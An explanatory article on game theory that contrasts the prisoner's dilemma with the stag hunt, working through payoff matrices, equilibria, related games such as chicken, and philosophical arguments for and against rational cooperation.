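# Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: how to tell them apart and why it changes the predicted outcome

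## The two stories and the terms needed to compare them

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In each game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In both games the players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists predict that rational players will defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but that in the stag hunt they may either both cooperate or both defect. Economists, philosophers and political scientists use the games to model trade, arms races and the social contract, and they sometimes disagree about which game fits a given case.

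### The prisoners

The police have charged two men with committing an offence together and are keeping them apart so that they cannot talk. Each man may confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, he gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free. Albert Tucker, a mathematician at Princeton, put these terms on a one-page handout for a guest lecture at Stanford University in May 1950. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reprints them. Staying silent is the cooperative move, because it helps the partner, and confessing is defecting.

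If one of the men expects his partner to confess, confessing will cost him one unit and silence will cost him two, so he should confess. If he expects his partner to stay silent, confessing will earn him one unit and silence will earn him nothing, so again he should confess. His partner can reason the same way. Both confess and pay a fine they would have escaped by staying silent.

Most later versions use prison terms instead of fines. In the first published account, in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), a district attorney lacks the evidence to convict either man of the main crime, so if both stay silent, they get a light punishment on a trumped-up minor charge. The version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) adds that both prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about their accomplice's welfare.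 The story needs something like this because a prisoner who could not bear to see a friend in jail would rank the outcomes differently and would be playing a different game.

Historians usually credit the game itself to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked on military strategy. Early in 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Tucker wanted to make their game accessible to an audience of psychologists. Tucker remembered it a little differently in 1977, in a recollection published in Princeton University's *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (1985). He had planned to show the psychology students some games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but did not want them to think that game theory stopped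 there, so he "concocted" the prisoners to give a further example some psychological colour. He credits nobody else with the payoffs. He also remembers the example as the "prisoner's dilemma", but the handout is titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", and Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García point out that the name "prisoner's dilemma" does not appear in it. The earliest known use in print is Luce and Raiffa's.

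### The hunters and the rowers

The other story is almost two centuries older. In *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men*, written for a 1754 competition held by the Academy of Dijon, Rousseau imagines a group of men hunting a deer. Each man understands that he has to stay at his post. But Rousseau has no doubt that if a hare came within reach of one of them, the man would go after it "without scruple".

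The hunting story leaves out too much to be a game yet. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, lists some of the gaps: what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, and whether two hunters might both decide to chase the hare. The answers affect which game the story describes. If the others could bring the deer down without the man who ran off, and would still give him his share, he would do better by running off in most circumstances, and the story would be much closer to that of the prisoners.

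Skyrms fills the gaps by assuming that each hunter chooses only between deer and hare, that a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on what anyone else does, and that nobody can catch a deer alone. For two hunters, Skyrms sets the value of a successful deer hunt at 4 for each, hunting hare at 3, and hunting deer alone at 0. A hunter should stay with the deer if he trusts his companion to do the same, and otherwise take the hare.

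The same structure appears in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where two men row a boat together "by an agreement or convention" although neither has promised the other anything. Each man does best if both row. The boat needs both of them, so a man who stops gets the same result whether or not the other keeps rowing. A man who rows alone does worst, because he wastes his effort. Unlike a prisoner, who gains by betraying a silent partner, neither rower can gain by resting while the other works. Hume also describes two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own in common, where each can see that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part.

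Skyrms made these points in March 2001, in a presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. The game was not new, and some authors already called it the assurance game, after a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen. But social philosophers had written much less about it than about the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms argued that the stag hunt should be the focal point for theories of the social contract, partly because a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt when the same people play it repeatedly. The prisoner's dilemma still gets most of the attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results.

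### Reading a payoff matrix

To compare the stories, game theorists reduce each one to a payoff matrix. This is a table in which each row is a move open to one player, called Row, and each column is a move open to the other, called Column. The cell where their chosen moves meet contains their payoffs, with Row's first. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is to the player who gets it. It covers everything that player cares about, which may include money, freedom or the fate of a friend.

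Game A is a prisoner's dilemma, illustrated here with a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would rather have both caps than just one, and would rather have either cap than go without. Each must either hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Suppose each player values their original cap at 2, the preferred cap at 4, both caps together at 5, and no cap at 0.

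**Game A (prisoner's dilemma)**

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bill is the row player. If he keeps his cap and Rose gives him hers, the outcome is the lower left cell, where Bill has two caps and a payoff of 5 and Rose has nothing. If they swap, the outcome is the upper left cell, where each gets 4.

The game looks the same from both sides, so four numbers are enough to describe it. T (temptation) is a player's payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) is the payoff when both cooperate, P (punishment) is the payoff when both defect, and S (sucker) is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In Game A, T is 5, R is 4, P is 2 and S is 0. The names suit the prisoners better than the hunters, who have little temptation to defect on a cooperator, but the letters work for both games.

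Game B is a stag hunt. Cooperating now means hunting stag and defecting means hunting hare.

**Game B (stag hunt)**

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are the same as in Game A except for T, which is 3 instead of 5. A share of the stag is worth 4, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who goes after hare while the other goes after the stag has all the hares to himself and gets 3, while two hare hunters compete for the same animals and get 2 each. Skyrms leaves out this competition in his own numbers, so hunting hare is worth 3 in either case, but he also counts the version with competition as a stag hunt, as long as the effect is small.

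### Best replies, dominant strategies and Nash equilibria

A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Each of the two players needs a best reply to each of the other's two moves, so finding them all takes four comparisons.

In Game A, if Column cooperates, Row gets 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Defecting is Row's best reply in both cases. The same is true for Column, whose payoffs are the second numbers in the cells. Column gets 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating if Row cooperates, and 2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating if Row defects.

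Defecting is therefore each player's best reply whatever the other does, which makes it a dominant strategy. A player who has a dominant strategy does not need to guess what the other will do or know the other's payoffs.

Against a defector, a player in Game B gets the same payoffs as in Game A, 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so defecting is the best reply. Against a cooperator, however, cooperating yields 4 and defecting now yields only 3, so cooperating is the best reply. This holds for both Row and Column. So neither move is dominant, and a hunter's best move depends on what the other hunter does.

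The last term is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a pair of moves that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing moves alone. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking each cell to see whether either player would gain by such a change.

In Game A, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defecting and get 5 instead of 4. The two outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could switch and get 2 instead of 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 2. It gives each player 2, while mutual cooperation would give each 4. Nash's 1950 doctoral dissertation includes a game of this kind as the second of six examples, without particular emphasis.

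Flood and Dresher chose their game because it would be a hard test for the equilibrium prediction. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the details. The payoffs were in pennies and differed between the players, but defecting was dominant for each. In 100 rounds, constant defection by both players would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents, and constant cooperation by both would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. The pair whose play Flood reported in detail earned 40 cents and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium and well short of full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people tend to play Nash equilibria, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory.

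In a comment that Flood printed with the results, Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can react to what the other has done, rather than a hundred separate tests. The objection seems right, and it limits what the experiment can show about a single round of Game A. Flood and Dresher still kept their own interpretation.

Game B has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who switched alone from mutual cooperation would get 3 instead of 4. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for the same reason as in Game A, since a player who switched alone would drop from 2 to 0. The two mixed cells are not equilibria, and here both players would want to switch, because the cooperator could go from 0 to 2 by defecting and the defector could go from 3 to 4 by cooperating.

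In both games, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each player 2. The games differ only in T, which a player receives in a mixed cell, and the mixed cells are not equilibria in either game. Why, then, does lowering T from 5 to 3 change the prediction from one outcome to two?

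## The payoff conditions that separate the two games

Lowering T matters only when the other player cooperates, because a player facing a defector never gets T. Defecting on a cooperator raises a player's payoff by 1 in Game A and lowers it by 1 in Game B. The best reply to a cooperator is therefore to defect in Game A and to cooperate in Game B, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium only in Game B.

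### Two differences and four games

When both players have the same payoffs, the signs of two differences determine every best reply. T minus R is the gain from exploiting, which is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. P minus S is the loss from being exploited, which is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. In each case, defecting is the best reply to that opponent if the difference is positive, and cooperating is the best reply if it is negative. The two signs can combine in four ways.

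| Gain from exploiting (T−R) | Loss from being exploited (P−S) | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect |
| Negative | Positive | Stag hunt | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Positive | Negative | Chicken | One cooperates and the other defects |
| Negative | Negative | Concord | Both cooperate |

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" for the gain from exploiting the other player and "fear" for the loss from being exploited. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs, not emotions. In a prisoner's dilemma, both greed and fear give a player reason to defect, while in a stag hunt only fear does, and in chicken only greed does.

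Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving is the cooperative move. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves wins, and if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Swapping P and S in Game A gives a matrix for it:

**Chicken**

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
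| **Row defects** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver who expects the other to swerve should keep going and get 5 instead of 4. A driver who expects the other to keep going should swerve and get 2 instead of 0.

The same swap in Game B produces a game with no conflict in it. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, calls it Concord:

**Concord**

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
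| **Row defects** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the dominant strategy. Two players who care only about their own payoffs will both cooperate.

A small change in a story can change which game it describes. Chicken is also called the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather let the other shovel. Suppose clearing the road is worth b to each driver and takes effort worth c, which they split if both shovel. Then T is b, R is b − c/2, S is b − c and P is 0. The gain from exploiting is c/2, which is always positive. The loss from being exploited is c − b, which is negative as long as the road is worth clearing alone. If c is between b and 2b, a lone shoveller does worse than a driver who stays stuck, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In Bruns's version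 of the story, a lone shoveller wastes the effort, so the game is not chicken.

Some models, such as the donation game, cannot produce a stag hunt. In the donation game, each player can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c. T is b, R is b − c, P is 0 and S is −c, so the gain from exploiting and the loss from being exploited both equal c. No choice of b and c can make one positive and the other negative, as a stag hunt requires. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, point out that almost all recent theory on how reputation sustains cooperation uses this game. A stag hunt requires dropping the assumption that cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does. Hume's rowers violate it, because a second oar is worth a great deal when the first is in the water and nothing when it is not.

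Other models cover a range that excludes the stag hunt. *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (2026) models people drawing on a shared resource, with a positive gain from exploiting throughout the range. This rules out the stag hunt and Concord, so the sign of P − S determines whether the game is chicken or the prisoner's dilemma.

A prisoner's dilemma needs R to be above P as well as the two positive signs. Both signs are also positive in deadlock, which *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists with the order T > P > R > S. For example, swapping R and P in Game A gives T = 5, P = 4, R = 2 and S = 0. Defecting is still dominant, but there is no dilemma, because mutual defection gives each player 4 and mutual cooperation would give 2.

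If R is above P and there are no ties, the four payoffs can come in twelve orders. Only one of them, T > R > P > S, makes both T − R and P − S positive. Three have the signs of the stag hunt, three have those of chicken, and the other five make cooperation dominant. Authors who agree on the signs of the stag hunt still disagree about which of its three orders to call by that name.

### Games without a dominant move

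In a coordination game, such as the stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's move, so neither has a dominant move. But a game can lack dominant moves without being a coordination game.

In Chicken, the two equilibria are the outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other keeps going, which pay 2 to the driver who swerves and 5 to the other. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because if both drivers swerve, either could gain by keeping going. In a stag hunt, a hunter who trusts his companion to cooperate will cooperate too, but in Chicken, a driver who trusts the other to swerve will keep going. For this reason, Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, class the stag hunt as a coordination game and Chicken as an anti-coordination game.

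With more than two moves, a game can lack a dominant move and still have only one equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a third move, "neither". Here it is with the payoffs of Game A:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Row plays neither** | 0, 5 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

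Defecting is the best reply to cooperating (5) and to defecting (2). But if Column plays "neither", Row gets 5 for cooperating and only 4 for defecting, so defecting is not dominant. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, because "neither" always pays 0 and defecting always pays more, so no rational player will choose "neither". Once both players rule it out, Game A remains. A game without a dominant strategy can therefore still have only one stable outcome, and one has to look for the equilibria themselves to know whether it has more.

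### The border at T = R

Between Game A, where T is 5, and Game B, where T is 3, lies the case in which T is exactly 4, the same as R:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Against a defector, defecting is still better (2 instead of 0). Against a cooperator, both moves give 4. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone, but it is not strict, because a player who switched alone would do no worse. Mutual defection is strict, because a player who switched alone would drop from 2 to 0.

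The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this case differently. It groups the borders at T = R and P = S under the name "weak PD" and states that mutual defection is then no longer a strict equilibrium but is still the only equilibrium. At T = R both statements are wrong, as the matrix shows. At P = S the first is right and the second is wrong. If S in Game A is 2 instead of 0, a player facing a defector gets 2 for either move, so mutual defection is not a strict equilibrium. But both unequal outcomes are also equilibria, because the lone cooperator cannot gain by defecting and the defector would lose by cooperating (4 instead of 5). The same is true in chicken, which lies on the other side of this border.

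The encyclopedia's larger point, that it still seems rational to defect in these games, holds up better. When T = R, a player never does worse by defecting and sometimes does better. Mutual cooperation is stable only if each player is certain the other will cooperate, because a player who sees any chance that the other will defect has a higher expected payoff from defecting.

### Rival definitions of the stag hunt

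The usual definitions of the stag hunt all put R above T and P above S, but they differ on how T compares with P. This comparison cannot affect a player's best reply, because whether a defector gets T or P depends on the other player's choice. It does determine whether a defector wants the other player to hunt stag.

In Game B, a hare hunter wants the other player to hunt stag, because then they don't compete for hares. Skyrms's original numbers leave out that competition, so under those payoffs a hare hunter does not care what the other hunts. If two hare hunters could help each other, for example by driving hares towards one another, P would exceed T, and each would want the other to hunt hare.

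Peña and colleagues accept only the order R > T > P > S because, in their view, a move counts as "cooperation" only if each player wants the other to make it, regardless of his own move. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* applies the same test. Salahshour and Couzin also allow T to equal P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows T and P in either order, as long as both are below R and above S, but it swaps the reasons for the two orders. Competition between hare hunters lowers P and so puts T above it, as Skyrms saw, but the encyclopedia gives this competition as a reason for P to be above T.

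Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, use the narrowest definition of a stag hunt, reserving the name for the case where T equals P. They place this case on the boundary between two wider classes, which they call coordination dilemmas and simple coordination. In a coordination dilemma, everyone gains when more people make the better choice, including those who do not make it themselves. In simple coordination, those people do not gain, just as drivers who keep to the left gain nothing when others start keeping to the right.

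These differences matter when applying a result from one work to another. Peña and colleagues tested more than a million combinations of strategies and social norms to see which keep cooperation stable in prisoner's dilemmas, chicken games and stag hunts. Their class of stag hunts includes Game B but excludes the version Skyrms used to make the game well known among philosophers, because T and P are equal in that version.

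The broadest usage of "stag hunt" requires only that R exceed both T and P, and that P exceed S, so it includes games where T is the lowest payoff. Suppose R is 4, P is 2, S is 1 and T is 0. Both matching outcomes are still equilibria, but the worst result comes from defecting on a cooperator. A player who wants to avoid that result will cooperate, and mutual cooperation also gives both players their highest payoff. Bruns calls this order Coordination, and the encyclopedia's definition excludes it by keeping T above S. That seems sensible, since the difficulty in a stag hunt comes from the risk of hunting stag alone.

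### Players with different payoffs

So far both players have had the same payoffs. Suppose instead that Row has the payoffs of Game A and Column has those of Game B:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Row's dominant move is to defect. Column would like to cooperate with a cooperator, but if Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row is rational, Column can work out that Row will defect. Column's best reply is to defect too, and both get 2. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium if either player gains by defecting against a cooperator, so lowering T for only one player in Game A does not change the prediction.

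The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge PD" because, unlike in Game A, one player has to know the other's payoffs. If Column mistook Row for another stag hunter, Column might cooperate and get 0.

The example also contradicts the same encyclopedia entry's claim that a unique equilibrium in a two-move game always consists of dominant moves. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here, but defecting is not dominant for Column. The claim is true when both players have the same payoffs and there are no ties.

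Bruns works through other mixed pairs. The table shows where each pair ends up, using the payoffs in the matrices above.

| First player's payoffs | Second player's payoffs | Stable pair of moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Both defect | 2, 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | First defects, second cooperates | 5, 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Concord | First defects, second cooperates | 5, 2 |
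| Chicken | Concord | First defects, second cooperates | 5, 2 |
| Stag hunt | Concord | Both cooperate | 4, 4 |
| Stag hunt | Chicken | None | None |

In the three pairs that end at 5 and 2, the first player already has the best possible outcome and so has no reason to change the game. Bruns warns that reforms that change one side's payoffs at a time can get stuck at such a point. In the last pair, the stag hunter wants to match the other's move and the chicken player wants to do the opposite. Neither has a dominant move, and no pair of moves is stable, because one player would always rather have moved differently.

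### What depends on the order of the payoffs and what on their size

Apart from the remark about expected payoffs at T = R, everything so far depends only on the order of each player's payoffs. Economists call payoffs ordinal when only their order is meaningful, and cardinal when the distances between them are meaningful too. Raising T in Game A from 5 to 500 changes no best reply, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma with one equilibrium. This helps in practice because we can often tell which of two outcomes a government or company prefers without knowing by how much.

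When a player is unsure what the other will do, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Raising R in Game B from 4 to 6 keeps the order the same, but it lowers the confidence a hunter needs in his companion before hunting stag is the better bet. Adding the same number to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the analysis. Peña and colleagues use this to set the highest payoff to 1 and the lowest to 0. On that scale, Game A has T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.4 and S = 0.

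The size of the payoffs also determines whether mutual cooperation gives the two players their highest combined payoff. Many definitions of the prisoner's dilemma therefore require 2R to be greater than T + S. If T + S is greater than 2R, two players who meet repeatedly can do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Game A meets the condition, since 2R is 8 and T + S is 5. If T were 10, the order of the payoffs would be the same, but players who took turns would average 5 each, against 4 for cooperating every time.

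The players could gain even in a single round, without arranging who defects. Suppose T is 10 and each player independently cooperates with probability 3/4. Both cooperate with probability 9/16, each player is the lone defector with probability 3/16, and both defect with probability 1/16. Each player's expected payoff is 4 × 9/16 + 10 × 3/16 + 2 × 1/16, or 4.25, which is more than the 4 each would get if both were certain to cooperate.

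A stag hunt always meets the condition, because R is greater than both T and S. Two hunters cannot improve on hunting stag together every time by taking turns or leaving the choice to chance.

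## Why one game has a single predicted outcome and the other has two

A game can have an equilibrium without there being any good reason to expect people to play it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reason to expect mutual defection does not depend on the idea of an equilibrium at all. It rests on three premises:

1. The payoffs express everything each player cares about.
2. The players choose once, and neither choice affects the other.
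3. A rational player never makes a dominated move, which is a move that pays less than some alternative whatever the other player does.

Cooperating is dominated in Game A, so two rational players both defect.

Row can work this out without knowing Column's payoffs, or even whether Column is rational. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 4q from cooperating and 5q + 2(1 − q) from defecting. Defecting is better by 2 − q, which is at least 1. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. As Steven Kuhn notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument for defection doesn't need this assumption.

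Anyone who thinks it is rational to cooperate in Game A therefore has to reject one of the three premises, and people have tried rejecting each of them.

### Money payoffs and preferences

In *Game Theory* (2007), the economist Ken Binmore describes a prisoner's dilemma played for money. Alice and Bob can each either give the other $2 from a pot or take $1 from it for themselves. If both give, each gets $2, and if both take, each gets $1. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the taker gets $3. A player who cares only about money should take.

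But suppose Alice would feel so bad about taking from someone who had just given her $2 that she would pay $2 to avoid the feeling. Taking while Bob gives still earns her $3, but it is worth only $1 to her, less than the $2 she would get if both gave. If Bob feels the same way, their dollar payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but their preferences form a stag hunt. Each will give if they trust the other to give.

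Binmore thinks only the preferences count. He relies on the theory of revealed preference, in which payoffs summarise what a person would choose without explaining why. T is above R in Game A because Row would defect if Row knew Column was going to cooperate. Someone who would cooperate with a known cooperator is not in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the story or the cash prizes. On this view, kindness and loyalty cannot be counterexamples to the dominance argument, because the payoffs already include them. The argument also does not assume that people are selfish. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) allows the players any goals, provided they pursue them consistently.

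In *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae (2015) imagines several ways a prisoner might reason. One prisoner has trained as a commando and will stay silent whatever the punishment. Another thinks of himself as part of a team, which does better if both stay silent. A third would stay silent if he were sure his partner would too, but confesses for fear of ten years in prison. None of them would confess if he knew his partner was staying silent, so by Binmore's test none is in a prisoner's dilemma, and the third is a stag hunter.

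Amadae objects that game theorists leave out motives such as commitment and principle, so their prisoners care about their own jail time but not about whether they shortened it by lengthening someone else's. This is a fair description of the textbook story, but a less convincing objection to payoffs in Binmore's sense, because each cell of the matrix records what both players did. A prisoner who thinks betrayal is wrong can give a low payoff to the cells in which he betrays.

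If payoffs are whatever a person's choices reveal, rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma by definition. Critics of this defence complain that we cannot learn about anything real from a tautology. Binmore replies that nobody would say the same of 2 + 2 = 4. The comparison seems right, but we cannot work out from the dominance argument whether a particular trade or arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, just as we cannot work out from arithmetic alone how many apples are in a bag. To find out, we have to know what the players would do if they knew each other's moves. For example, we could tell Alice that Bob has already given her $2 and see whether she takes the dollar.

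If the payoffs are sums of money, it is easy to check that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the prediction that both players will defect can be wrong, and for beginners it often is. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that somewhat more than half of experimental subjects cooperate the first time they play for money. He thinks they are following a habit that suits the games they play in everyday life and will drop it once they learn that it doesn't pay, so he doesn't take their cooperation as evidence of what they want.

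His example comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who asked the Orma of East Africa to play a game in which each person decides how much to put into a common fund. They contributed generously. Her research assistants recognised the game at once as *harambee*, the village collections that pay for things like a new school. Villagers punish people who fail to contribute to a real harambee, but players couldn't punish each other in Ensminger's game. The Orma may have carried over a rule that makes sense in a real harambee.

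Other economists explain such behaviour by adding a concern for other people, or for fairness, to the payoffs. Binmore's test is whether payoffs fitted this way to one game predict what inexperienced players do in another, and in 2006 he knew of no case where they had. A single act of giving in Alice and Bob's game is consistent with either explanation.

### Players who reason alike

Two rational people in the same situation with the same information should come to the same conclusion. If so, Row and Column will make the same move, and both will get 4 or both will get 2. Since 4 is better, both should cooperate. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport, one of the first researchers to study the game, and to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who reached it independently.

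Cooperating can have the higher expected payoff even if the players aren't exact copies. Let k be the probability that Column makes the same move as Row, whichever move that is. Row's expected payoff is 4k from cooperating and 2k + 5(1 − k) from defecting, so the first is larger if k is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Whether that is a reason to cooperate depends on what one thinks expected payoffs should measure. Evidential decision theorists count what a move indicates as well as what it causes, so if Row's cooperating is a sign that Column is cooperating too, that counts in favour of cooperating. Causal decision theorists count only what a move causes. Row's move has no effect on Column's, and Row gets more by defecting whatever Column does, so on their view Row should defect.

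The two camps also disagree about Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if he expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more than taking it alone, but people who take only the closed box usually leave with a million, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand.

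The philosopher David Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players is a Newcomb problem for each of them. Suppose a player who cooperates puts a million dollars in the other's box, and a player who defects collects an extra thousand. Then T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is nothing. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when k is above 50.05%, so even a slight resemblance between the players is enough.

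Sasidevan and Sinha turn the symmetry argument into a general method, which they call co-action equilibrium. Each player assumes that both will cooperate with the same probability, p, and picks the p that is best on that assumption. In Game A each player's expected payoff is then p² + p + 2, which is highest when p is 1, so both cooperate. If T is 10 instead of 5, it is −4p² + 6p + 2, which is highest when p is 3/4, the mixture that gives each player 4.25 on average. In Game B the expected payoff is 3p² − p + 2, which is again highest when p is 1, so players who reason this way cooperate in both games. They also cooperate in every other stag hunt, because R is the highest payoff.

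Binmore calls the symmetry argument "the fallacy of the twins". If Alice and Bob are both rational, they may well make the same choice, but only because each has found the rational one. Bob will not copy whatever Alice chooses. If defecting is rational, both defect, which is also a symmetric outcome.

This objection seems to defeat the claim that symmetry alone makes cooperation rational. Sasidevan and Sinha believe they have avoided it, since players who randomise can end up in any of the four cells. But in their method each player chooses p for both players, and a real player controls only their own probability. The reasoning would suit someone who chose for both players, such as a person writing one set of instructions for two copies of a machine. Binmore allows something similar for genetic twins whose genes fix their behaviour, though he would call that a one-player game.

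He also replies, more briefly, that players whose choices are correlated at all are not choosing independently, and so are not in a prisoner's dilemma. This is less persuasive, because correlation doesn't change the payoffs, and the dominance argument allows correlated choices as long as neither affects the other. An evidential decision theorist can grant all of this and still cooperate with a near-copy. Kuhn reports that each side still has committed supporters.

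If one player's choice really influenced the other's, the premise would fail, but cooperation would not always follow. Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first, but he expects no help in return, so he gives none and both lose their harvests. In Game A, a player who moves second gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator and only 4 for cooperating. A first player who knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other is rational can foresee the defection, so he defects too. Repeating the game is more likely to produce cooperation, because a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow.

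### Constrained maximization

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued that it can be rational to cooperate even though defecting would pay more. He thought that people should ask which disposition it pays to have as well as which move pays. A constrained maximizer, in his terms, cooperates with people who would cooperate in return and defects on everyone else. Suppose that people can see each other's dispositions, and that anyone who is not a constrained maximizer always defects. With the payoffs of Game A, the choice of disposition then looks like this:

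| | Column is constrained | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is constrained** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Row always defects** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Being constrained is never worse than always defecting, and it is better when the other player is constrained too.

Binmore works through the same table and accepts this result, but says that it belongs to a different game, one in which the players choose dispositions. It may well be rational to choose constraint in that game, but that doesn't make it rational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma itself. He also doubts that people can bind themselves in advance, or that others can tell when they have, remarking that if they could, nobody could play poker and politicians would be incorruptible.

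The argument still holds if some deception succeeds, so the poker objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose that Column is constrained and always recognises a sincere partner, but catches an impostor only with probability d. Row gets 4 by being sincere. An impostor gets 5 when he fools Column and 2 when he doesn't, or 5 − 3d on average. Sincerity therefore gives Row a higher average payoff if Column catches more than one impostor in three.

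It is harder to explain why Row would stick to the plan. Once Column judges Row sincere and is about to cooperate, Row gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. Kuhn asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when ignoring it would bring a higher payoff. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, asks what evidence there is that people have internal mechanisms that commit them to their intentions, and why evolution would have preserved them.

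The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids this problem by treating the question as one about design. His players are computer programs that can read one another, and a program follows its code even when another move would give it a higher payoff. But the rule "cooperate if the other would cooperate in return" doesn't clearly determine a move when two programs using it meet, because each must first work out what the other will do. Danielson wrote an approximation of the rule that cooperates with copies of itself.

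He also found a better rule, reciprocal cooperation. Reciprocal cooperators cooperate only with players who would cooperate if they did and defect if they didn't. They do as well as constrained maximizers against defectors, against constrained maximizers and against their own copies. But against a program that cooperates with everyone, they defect and get 5, while a constrained maximizer gets 4. This is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted to show that morality is in a person's own interest, because self-interest favors a disposition that exploits players who always cooperate.

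### Why the argument stops short in the stag hunt

In Game B, if Column cooperates with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 4q from cooperating and 3q + 2(1 − q) from defecting. Defecting is better by 2 − 3q, which is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when q is above 2/3. In Game A the difference was always positive. Neither move is dominated in Game B, so Row's best move depends on how likely Column is to cooperate.

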